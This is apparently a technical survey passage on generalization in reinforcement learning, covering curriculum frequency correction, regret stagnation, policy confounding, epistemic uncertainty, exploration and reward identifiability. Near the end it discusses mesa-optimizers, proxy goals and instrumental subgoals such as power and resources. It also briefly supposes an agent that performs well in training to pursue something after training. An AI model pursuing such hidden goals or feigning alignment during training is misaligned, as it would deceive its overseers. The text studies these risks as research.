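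Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the policy is close to the best one for the true frequencies, even in situations that arise only in rare levels. The method needs a simulator that can be reset to any state, or a learned model to replace it. It also needs the true frequencies of the hidden parameters, which a developer might get from weather records or the rules of a card game. The driving experiment also gave the method a perfect record of which stretches had ice, so its results show what the correction can do without a learned model's errors.

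### Tests with fruit and racing cars

The first test was a game in which the agent breaks through locked doors in up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is right 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when it is, while the banana gives 10 when it is right. An agent that reaches the last room averages 3.0 if it always chooses the banana and 2.1 if it always chooses the apple.

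Under robust PLR, the share of levels where the apple was right rose and fell as the generator shifted toward levels the agent got wrong. The agent never settled on the banana, and robust PLR performed worst of all the methods. Domain randomization kept the right frequencies, but its agent struggled to get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. An agent trained with naive grounding learned to choose the banana and solved levels with more rooms. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this game, because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

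The two corrections give different results in the driving test. Jiang and colleagues trained driving policies on random tracks and tested them on longer tracks copied from Formula 1. The table gives the average return over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
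| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true mixture, both corrections clearly beat uncorrected PLR. PLR also scored 38 points below domain randomization, but that gap is less than twice the standard error of either average (21 and 23), so it is only weak evidence that an uncorrected curriculum is worse than none. SAMPLR's extra practice made no difference on the true mixture but helped a lot on icier tracks.

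However, PLR led to the opposite error from the one in the car example. It trained the cars on less ice than domain randomization did, probably because dry tracks allow higher returns, which raise the regret estimates. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the generator scores levels, and a curriculum can make an agent take too much risk as well as too little.

### Simpler corrections

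A developer who knows both the true and the training frequencies can also weight each result by the true frequency divided by the training frequency, a technique called importance sampling. In the icy-road example, each icy trip would count 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 times and each dry trip 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times. Driving fast then averages 7 again, even though half of the training trips are icy. *FIRE* (2022) uses importance sampling to train a system that decides when to move or back up computing services. Rare events occur more often in its training than in reality, and the weights correct for the difference.

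Mixing in some realistic training only partly corrects a shifted distribution. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* reserves 20% of its simulation budget for the target environment to prevent the training distribution from drifting. If the car's other 80% of trips came from a curriculum with ice on half of them, ice would still appear on 41% of all trips. Keeping ice below the break-even rate would mean taking no more than about 3.7% of trips from that curriculum.

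A developer has to check the frequencies of anything the agent can't observe, as well as which conditions the training covers. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises developers to check that the final training distribution covers the conditions of deployment. That check alone isn't enough, since the car's curriculum passes it by including both dry and icy roads.

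### When the largest regret can't fall

Hidden parameters also set a lower limit on regret, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for each level. That policy drives slowly on an icy road and fast on a dry one, but the agent can't observe the ice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent's average regret is the sum of its shortfall from the best single policy for the mixture and an irreducible part that no policy can avoid. With 5% ice, always driving slowly has an average regret of 3.8, of which 1 is shortfall and 2.8 is irreducible.

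For a choice like this one, *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) multiplies each hidden state's probability by the loss from taking the wrong action in that state. The smaller of the two products is the irreducible part of the loss. For the car, the products are 0.05 × 56 = 2.8 and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so the irreducible part is 2.8. A better internal representation of the road can't reduce it, because the car's observations don't contain the information needed to tell the two states apart.

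A generator that maximizes regret will keep choosing such levels. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with T-shaped mazes in which an invisible goal lies to the left or the right. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1, so an agent that guesses at random averages 0 and has a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so even an agent that never solves one has a regret of no more than 0.9. At equilibrium the generator picks only T-mazes, half with the goal on each side. The minimax regret guarantee still holds, because the agent's worst-case regret is as low as it can be, but the agent gets no practice in ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

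As Beukman and colleagues point out, this also breaks SAMPLR's assumption that the curriculum includes every level that can occur in deployment. SAMPLR can correct the frequency of ice only on the tracks a generator chooses, so the car gets no training on tracks that never appear.

### ReMiDi

Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds:

1. Train on high-regret levels in the usual way, ideally until regret stops falling.
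2. Store those levels and keep the agent's behaviour fixed in any situation that could arise in them.
3. Start a new store that accepts only levels the agent can tell apart from the stored ones, and train on the highest-regret levels among these.
4. Repeat with further stores.

In the example, the first round deals with the T-mazes. Because every T-maze looks the same to the agent, the second round excludes them and moves on to ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that if every round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and no round raises the worst-case regret on the levels that remain. In practice, they ran each round for a fixed number of updates and used two to four stores.

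One test compared ReMiDi with robust PLR in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which one, and in the others it has to guess, with stakes ten times as high. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. When they had to guess, both agents were right about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, the ReMiDi agent always chose correctly, while the PLR agent failed. In a robotics test, some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot couldn't know. In ordinary conditions, a simulated ant scored 257 at walking when trained with ReMiDi and −50 when trained with robust PLR. Three other robots showed the same pattern.

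The agent still learned something in at least one test, where the generator could blindfold it. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on blindfolded mazes, but it still solved many ordinary test mazes.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In those benchmarks, one policy can often do well on every level, and imprecise regret estimates also reduce the problem. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also has to determine which situations could arise in which levels. They could compute this exactly only because their environments were simple. ReMiDi doesn't correct frequencies, so it would leave the car driving slowly on 14 trips out of 15.

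Changing the score may help too. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) treats stagnation as a known flaw of regret and describes learnability as a leading alternative. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. In the T-mazes, it avoids stagnation only if the agent settles on a side. An agent that always turns left has a success rate of either 100% or 0% in each maze, so every T-maze scores 0. If it turns at random, its success rate is 50%, and every T-maze gets the maximum score of 0.25.

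A curriculum may seem stuck for reasons other than irreducible regret. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles and found that, in the most complex setting, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agents rarely solved. This resembles stagnation, though they didn't establish that the regret was irreducible. Performance improved under the same curriculum rule when they limited the size of the network's weights and changed how it learned to predict returns, so at least some of the failure came from the learner rather than from a limit set by hidden information.

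### The same error in classification

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that supervised learning is a single-step decision problem. The icy-road example also has a single step, so a classifier that labelled each trip "fast" or "slow" would make the same mistake if its training data contained too many icy trips.

Statisticians call the harmless case covariate shift and the harmful case prior probability shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in how common the inputs are while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The best prediction then stays the same too, although an imperfect classifier may still do worse. In prior probability shift, the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same, and the best prediction can change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of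 a disease outbreak, during which the same symptoms should lead to a diagnosis more often. Despite the name Jiang and colleagues chose, the icy road is closer to prior probability shift, because only the frequencies of dry and icy roads change, not how they look.

Medical prediction has a close parallel to the curriculum that shows too much ice. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 2,695 patients, 19% of whom had cancer. They trained some models on data rebalanced to 50% malignant, and these models overestimated the log-odds of cancer by 1.3 to 1.5. The change in class frequencies alone should produce an error of ln(0.808/0.192) = 1.44, enough to turn a true risk of 19% into an estimate of 50%. Rebalancing made the models no better at ranking patients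 by risk. With the decision threshold lowered from 50% to 19%, the models trained on the original data caught a similar share of cancers to the rebalanced models, with a similar rate of false alarms.

Reweighting hidden groups has the same effect. Balancing the Waterbirds groups helped the classifier with water birds on land, but it also meant training on data where water birds appear on land as often as on water, and average accuracy fell. Balancing removes the spurious cue by changing how often it holds in training, so whether it helps depends on how often the cue holds in deployment.

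Stagnation also has a counterpart in supervised learning, where group DRO struggles with noisy groups because some of their loss is unavoidable. Using regret instead of loss removes some of this unavoidable part, but not what comes from hidden parameters.

### What is different for agents

These errors are probably more common in agent training, because adaptive curricula are more common there. Jiang and colleagues note that such curricula have generally had less impact in supervised learning, and they leave their effects in that setting to future work.

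A more basic difference is that the error is easier to repair in a classifier. If a classifier outputs probabilities, a developer can multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its true frequency to its training frequency, then rescale the results to sum to one. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that a correction of this type works well without retraining if the developer first calibrates the probabilities. A policy usually outputs only how likely it is to take each action. A car that has learned to drive slowly gives the developer no estimate of the probability of ice to adjust, so the developer has to make the correction during training.

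A false frequency can also change whether an agent gathers information before acting. Suppose the car can test its brakes before each trip, which lowers its reward by 2.5 but shows for certain whether the road is icy. With ice on 5% of trips, testing and then choosing the right speed earns 7.3 on average, compared with 7 for always driving fast. With ice on half of the trips, testing earns 5.5, compared with 6 for always driving slowly. A car trained on the icy curriculum would therefore skip the test, even though testing would have made the shift harmless.

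## When the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading cue

A car that always skips its brake test never collects the observations that would show which roads are icy. A classifier's predictions don't limit its training data in this way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed that a policy can create a spurious correlation that the environment itself doesn't contain, which they call policy confounding. Here the agent produces the misleading cue by getting good at its task, whereas the coloured digits and the cheese in the corner were misleading because someone built the data that way.

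### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal, but only in the starting cell. It then has to cross the maze to a green goal at the top right or a purple goal at the bottom right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, -1 for reaching the other one, and -0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location, and its network receives a stack of recent observations, so it can remember the signal.

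Training then goes through four stages:

1. At first the agent wanders. When it is in the upper part of the maze, it may have seen either colour, so only remembering the signal tells it which goal is right.
2. The cost per step favours short routes. The agent learns to go up immediately after green and down immediately after purple.
3. From then on, every episode that passes through the upper path began with green. In the new training data, location predicts the right goal as well as the signal does.
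4. Remembering the signal beyond the first step no longer raises the return. The network can stop using it without losing any reward, and more practice on the same two paths gives it no reason to start again.

The habit depends on the two routes staying apart. If they shared a cell near the end, the agent would still need its memory there.

To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent that remembers the signal can walk back, while one that relies on its location carries on to the wrong goal. Both paths were available in the original maze, so only the agent's route is unusual. The researchers use the term "out-of-trajectory generalization" for the ability to cope with such routes.

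The agent's behaviour looks like goal misgeneralization, since it moves competently towards the wrong goal, but the misleading cue has a different source. In CoinRun, the cue exists because the designers always put the coin on the right. In the T-Maze, each signal is equally compatible with either path until the agent settles on one.

### Enough information for one policy

The formal account concerns the state representation, Φ, which is the part of the agent's history that its network uses. A representation is Markov if it contains everything needed to predict what follows. For rewards, this means that

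R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) for every state s and action a

and a similar condition covers the next state. In the T-Maze, the signal and the location together meet this standard. Location alone doesn't, because entering the green goal can earn 1 or cost 1.

A representation is π-Markov if the same conditions hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail elsewhere. Once the agent has settled into its two paths, location alone is π-Markov, so it is sufficient for that policy but not for one that takes other routes.

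Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator from the study of causes. It means setting a variable directly, however the policy would normally have brought it about:

- R(at the green goal) = +1
- R(do(at the green goal)) = +1 or −1

The first line describes what the settled agent observes, and the second describes what can happen if something else puts the agent there. A representation is confounded by the policy when the two differ. Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the agent can follow a policy using fewer variables than a minimal Markov representation contains.

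A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If the agent always takes the same route from the same starting point, a clock predicts its position perfectly, and the agent could choose its moves using the clock alone.

In the coloured digits, colour was equally reliable whatever the network did. In the T-Maze, location is a poor guide to the signal while the agent explores, but it becomes more reliable as the agent gets better at following its two routes, and is perfectly reliable once the agent has settled into them.

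### What the experiments found

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN), and averaged the results over ten runs. PPO learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from a replay buffer, which also holds experience from older policies.

The PPO agents' return in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as they committed to particular paths, while their return in the ordinary maze stayed high. They had therefore learned to cope with the ice and then lost the ability. DQN agents with a large replay buffer still performed optimally in both mazes long after they had settled on a policy.

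To check that the PPO agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers switched its colour in the network's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch changed them a great deal in the top right of the maze. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while in the starting cell it kept growing. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the test measures only whether the policy uses the signal. Information about the signal may remain in the network, as information about the background did in the bird classifiers whose last layer Kirichenko and colleagues retrained.

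The same pattern appeared in two other grid worlds:

- **Key2Door.** The agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it learns that being close to the door means having the key. At test it starts near the door without the key.
- **Diversion.** The agent learns a route along the top row and ignores the part of its input that gives the row. At test a barrier forces it down to the bottom row. Nothing is hidden from the agent here, so policy confounding doesn't require a memory task.

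The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all make the training paths more varied. A DQN agent in the T-Maze generalized with a buffer of 100,000 experiences but got worse with one of 10,000, because the small buffer soon held only experiences from the agent's latest behaviour. Keeping 10% random exploration until the end of training solved this problem, and replacing 20% of actions with random ones solved it for PPO. Added randomness also helped in Diversion but failed in Key2Door.

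These worlds are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks. They point to related findings in larger environments, including game-playing agents that based their actions on an on-screen timer or on background clouds that correlated with their progress.

### How the advantage function affects habits

PPO normally scores actions with the advantage function, which is the expected return from an action minus the average expected return at that point:

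A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Researchers mainly use it to make training less noisy. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argued that it also works against policy confounding. If the network's view of the world is Φ, the advantage can be rewritten as

A = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

P is this state-action pair's share of all the pairs that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. As a habit becomes more common, P approaches 1 and the habit gets smaller updates.

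Suau calculated the effect in Key2Door for an agent next to the door that considers only its location.

| | Q-value | Advantage, best action taken 50% of the time | Advantage, best action taken 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moves to the door with the key** | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| **Moves to the door without the key** | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

An agent trained on Q-values gets the same strong push towards the door each time it arrives with the key, and no push away when it arrives without the key. An agent trained on advantages gets almost no push for the habitual move once the policy is good, but a large correction for the rare mistake.

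The difference between the two scores matters only because training uses limited batches of experience. Averaged over all possible experience, they give the same update. But a batch in which the agent always has the key contains no mistakes to correct, and Q-values keep reinforcing the habit.

In all three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly at test. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, where PPO failed although it uses advantages by default. Suau suspects the cause was a common implementation step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If a batch consists mostly of habitual moves with tiny advantages, rescaling makes those advantages large. In Key2Door, agents passed the test only when trained without this step.

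The table brings together the results of both papers.

| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default settings | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| DQN, large replay buffer | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Added random actions | Worked | Failed | Helped |
| PPO on Q-values, larger batches | Little effect | Helped | Helped |
| PPO on advantages, not rescaled | Worked | Worked | Worked |

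Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments. The advantage function can't correct a mistake that the agent never makes in training. In the T-Maze, agents trained on unscaled advantages kept using various routes instead of settling on two, so part of the benefit may come from the more varied data from those routes.

### Whether more varied levels help

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where training on several levels wasn't enough, though the invariance argument is a reason to train on more. The world is a cross with the goal at its centre. Each of four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. On the direct path to the goal, the colour always indicates the right move. A PPO agent solved all four levels but failed when the background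 was white.

The agent can also move between the ends of the cross, though it never needs to. If it trains from every reachable position, each colour appears with each position, and colour stops predicting the move. Agents trained in roughly this way coped with the new background. They trained on the same four levels as the other agents but learned from more of each level.

The T-Maze suggests a harder case, though this is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. Suppose a developer trains the agent on a thousand T-Mazes with different lengths and wall patterns. In each one, the agent can still go up for green and down for purple, so "the upper path means green" holds in every level. Neither pooling the levels nor invariant risk minimization gives the network a reason to drop the cue, because the cue's relation to the reward is the same in all of them. A regret-seeking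 generator wouldn't help either, since the agent's regret is zero in every level.

Levels that push the agent off its usual paths should help. In an icy maze, an agent with the habit gets −1 at the end instead of +1, so its regret is about 2. If the designers have made ice adjustable, a generator with accurate regret estimates would keep producing such mazes until the habit went away. Blocked routes and random starting cells should have a similar effect, provided the agent sometimes reaches the same place with a different signal in memory. A narrow passage that both routes must share would instead prevent the habit from forming.

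Random actions fail in Key2Door, which fits this reasoning. In Suau's version of the corridor, an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door. If it takes the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. Random actions add variety close to the usual path, but they rarely bring the agent to the door without the key. Starting some episodes beside the door without the key would provide that experience immediately.

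### Why the best single guess is a poor repeated policy

Classifiers and agents differ in a second way, even if the agent has no bad habits. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) considered an agent that sees everything relevant in an unfamiliar level but hasn't had enough training to interpret what it sees.

They illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better choice. In new zoos, it may read fewer than 95% of the maps correctly. Looking through the windows would then be better, but training never favoured it.

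The map shows where the otters are, but for this robot their location is effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this idea as an epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process). Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from those consistent with the training data. The agent sees the state of that environment but not which one it is. If the probabilities assumed for the environments are right, the average return in this imagined task equals the expected return at test.

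Unlike the uncertainty about the invisible ice, this uncertainty could be removed with more training data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which applies the framework to learning from recorded data, describes it as uncertainty about a single true environment.

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a guessing game to compare agents directly with classifiers. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the picture stays the same. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

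Suppose the agent gives a new picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat (these numbers are invented). If the probabilities are accurate, the average number of wrong guesses is as follows.

| Strategy | One guess allowed | Up to 20 guesses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Either label at random | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" two-thirds of the time | 0.4 | 0.8 |
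| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Always choosing the most probable label is as good as any strategy when the agent has one guess, but it is the worst of the four when the agent can guess repeatedly. If the picture shows a coat and the agent considers another label more probable, it makes the same mistake 20 times. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, points out that even completely random guessing would eventually find the label.

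The best strategy is a process of elimination, which requires remembering earlier guesses. Without memory, the agent should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. The square roots are 0.89 for the shirt and 0.45 for the coat, so the agent should choose "shirt" about two-thirds of the time, as the table shows.

A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned the poor strategy. It classified the training pictures well enough that a second guess had no value there, and on test pictures it repeated its wrong guesses. Two modified agents matched it in training but did better on the test pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried labels in order of probability, eliminating each wrong one.

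Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent should take the known route through a familiar maze but may do better to try several routes in an unfamiliar one. Combining the best policies for each possible environment can fail too. Suppose that one of two buttons earns 1 per press and the other loses 2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Pressing either one loses 0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should press neither, even though pressing one of them is the best choice in each possible environment. An agent with memory should press one to learn which button it is, because it loses 0.5 on average on the first press but can then earn 1 on each later one.

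### The Procgen result and later work

Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels, and penalizes each policy for departing from a combined one. The combined policy can choose any action that at least one of the four favours, so when they disagree it can try several actions instead of repeating one.

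They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a suite of video games with program-generated levels. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP achieved higher returns than PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's return on unseen levels fell during training and ended below that of an untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that accounting for uncertainty could help in tasks other than the guessing game.

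Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to language models. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) argues that standard reinforcement learning gives a model little incentive to check and revise its answers, because a policy that answers correctly at once needs fewer tokens. Checking becomes worthwhile when the model is uncertain about a new problem. *ECHO* (2026) constructs tasks in which the environment reveals the next piece of hidden information only if the agent uses the last piece correctly. An agent that updates its beliefs always succeeds in these tasks, and the paper proves that such an agent can strictly outperform agents that ignore their beliefs.

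### Collecting evidence that breaks a correlation

An agent's actions affect what data it sees, so they can create a misleading cue but can also uncover evidence against one. An agent in a maze can walk to a part it hasn't seen, whereas a classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass can't collect a picture of a cow on a beach.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) isolated this benefit in a five-by-five grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and in another at test, with the same goal. It stored a separate value for each cell, so it had no network that could learn a misleading representation. An agent that took occasional random actions learned the training route but often did poorly from the new start. An agent that sought out actions it had rarely tried found the best route from both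 starts, because exploring cells that were useless in training had given it the information it needed at test. The paper also introduced a method that directs exploration towards situations where more data would reduce uncertainty, and this method set new records for unseen levels on Procgen and another game benchmark.

More exploration doesn't always improve generalization, though. Weltevrede and colleagues compared several methods in a grid of four connected rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 test levels. An agent that kept exploring throughout training visited more of the rooms than one trained with their own method, Explore-Go, but generalized worse. They attribute this to inaccurate value estimates. The exploring agent encountered many situations without learning what good behaviour could achieve in them, and inaccurate estimates can introduce new spurious correlations.

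Explore-Go begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, of random length, and then lets the agent pursue its goal from wherever it ends up. The agent learns only from the second part, so it practises finishing the task from many unusual positions. This is close to the random starting cells that Key2Door seems to need. Explore-Go improved results with several algorithms, including in a first-person maze, though most of the tests involved reaching a location. Exploration also can't expose the agent to anything its training levels don't contain. As *Explore-Go* (2024) notes, an agent can respond correctly in every state it could reach in training and still do arbitrarily badly in others.

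Acting also lets an agent discover its own mistakes. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One played, and the other learned from the same data in the same order without controlling the game. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. If the active agent overestimates a move, it tries the move and sees the actual result. The passive agent may overestimate a different move, and its data may never correct that error. Even a passive agent that started as an exact copy of a trained one got rapidly worse in all but the easiest games when it learned only from that agent's play. The gap narrowed when the active agent made more random moves. Narrow data that support a habit can therefore be adequate for the agent that produces them without being adequate for another agent.

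However, an agent can learn how to gather evidence without acting during training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent purely to imitate an expert. In each episode, the expert changed five variables one at a time, observed the effects, and then used what it had found to maximize one of them. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E. At test, D was an important influence on E, and the agent had to maximize E. It carried out the experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of correlation-based rules, and further tests showed that it had to intervene rather than only observe. A cue in each episode indicated which variable to maximize, so the experiments only had to reveal how the variables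 were connected.

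## What stays the same across environments when the target is a reward

Lampinen and colleagues' agent gets a cue that indicates what to maximize, but most reinforcement-learning agents get only a reward. The reward scores what they do without specifying its purpose, so several goals may be consistent with the invariance argument's conclusion.

### What "invariant" means for a goal

In classification, anyone with the data can check whether a feature is invariant. Each of the coloured digits has a shape, a colour and a label, so the check is to count how often each feature matches the label in each environment.

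The data contain observations, actions and rewards. A goal isn't an input, so people have to infer it from these. Suppose every training maze has one piece of cheese, in a different place each time. The cheese is the only yellow object, and touching it switches on a light. The reward program outputs 1 when the light comes on. A mouse that does well in these mazes could have the goal of reaching the cheese, reaching something yellow, or turning on the light.

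| Maze | Goal: cheese | Goal: something yellow | Goal: the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training maze | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| White cheese and a yellow ball | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the ball | Goes to the cheese |
| Yellow cheese and a nearby light switch | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the switch |

All three goals have zero regret in every training maze, and a million more mazes of the same kind wouldn't change that.

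Classifiers have a similar problem. If every cow in the photographs wears a bell, the bell and the cow's shape are both invariant, and the labels fit both equally well. One correctly labelled cow without a bell would separate them. Similarly, a maze with white cheese would distinguish a mouse that seeks yellow things from one that seeks cheese. But adding a maze with a light switch would make the problem worse, because the program gives reward for the light, so training there would favour the mouse that goes to the switch.

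Two goals can also coincide because achieving one is a means to achieving the other. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds and is the only way to turn it on. If the reward depends on the lamp, an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training selects agents by their actions, which are identical here.

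### How much variety can reveal

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, gives the invariance argument some support. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about the reward's units from ambiguity that more experiments can remove. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Other ambiguities remain only because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments.

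For example, suppose a mouse can have either cheese or water, and each extra step reduces a reward's value by 10%. If both are equally close and the mouse takes the cheese, the observer learns only that it prefers cheese. If the mouse still takes the cheese when it is four steps farther away than the water, but takes the water when the difference is five steps, then it values water 59% to 66% as much as cheese. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how actions change the state needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. The proof excludes agents that are indifferent to everything.

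*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to an added constant. The result holds for agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their choices, provided that the environments differ in a suitable way.

If a trained agent behaves optimally in enough well-chosen environments, these results seem to imply that its goal must match the training reward. But they rest on assumptions that may not hold for a trained agent:

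- **The agent behaves optimally.** Training may stop at a policy that is only close to the best, such as heading for the corner.
- **The observer knows what the reward could depend on.** If the list of possible states leaves out the light, no experiment can show that the mouse cares about it.
- **The agent treats each environment as a separate problem.** An agent that performs well now to achieve something after training would look the same as one that values the training reward.

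Even unlimited data may be consistent with several reward functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for several common kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours. But predicting an agent's behaviour may not require knowing its exact reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is weaker than knowing the reward function exactly but is enough for generalizing to unknown environments.

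### Why variety favours agents that search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse training makes it more likely that an agent will pursue a goal at all. They call a learned program that itself searches for good actions a mesa-optimizer. In their toy model, an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total amount of optimization, P, to spend. It can tune the agent's response to each situation separately, or it can build a search procedure that the agent uses in all of them. If a search procedure of strength x costs f(x) to build, the best x maximizes

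(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term, the tuning available for each situation, shrinks as N grows. The second term isn't divided by N, because the agent can apply its whole search to whatever situation it is in. The table uses P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², both of which are invented.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best strength of search (x) | Tuning for each situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 5,000 |
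| 20 | 10 | 495 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

In the model by Hubinger and colleagues, nearly all of the agent's ability comes from tuning when there are two kinds of situation, and all of it comes from search when there are 200. They acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. The model also doesn't specify what the agent searches for.

They suggest that complex environments may even favour proxies, because an agent whose goal is a useful proxy doesn't have to work out why it is useful. Their example is evolution, which in effect selected humans for reproduction. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. A proxy saves more reasoning in a complex environment, which also contains more possible proxies.

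Choosing environments adversarially, as a UED generator does, could counteract this. For every goal that training would reach more easily than the intended one, the environments would have to include a situation where the two conflict and training rewards the intended choice. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this may be very hard when the intended goal is complicated. If goals with shorter descriptions are easier to reach, a goal that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter rivals, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion. But a single level can rule out many rivals, so far fewer levels may be needed.

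### Subgoals that are useful everywhere

Some rival goals are hard to rule out because they help the agent earn reward in nearly every level. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as dusty floors are the easiest source of dust, but it may later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a survey of the goals a hypothetical future AI might have, lists knowledge, power and resources as subgoals that are useful in many settings.

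New layouts won't remove such a subgoal if it stays useful in all of them, but it can disappear if training includes levels where pursuing it too far reduces the reward, such as those in Keys and Chests with more keys than chests.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that a subgoal like gathering resources doesn't earn the highest reward unless other motivations accompany it. Strong optimization should therefore correct an agent that keeps collecting keys instead of opening chests. This correction is weaker if collecting too many keys doesn't reduce reward in training, or if episodes are too short for the agent to do so, because the agent could then pursue the subgoal for its own sake without losing reward.

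### Reward and selection as goals

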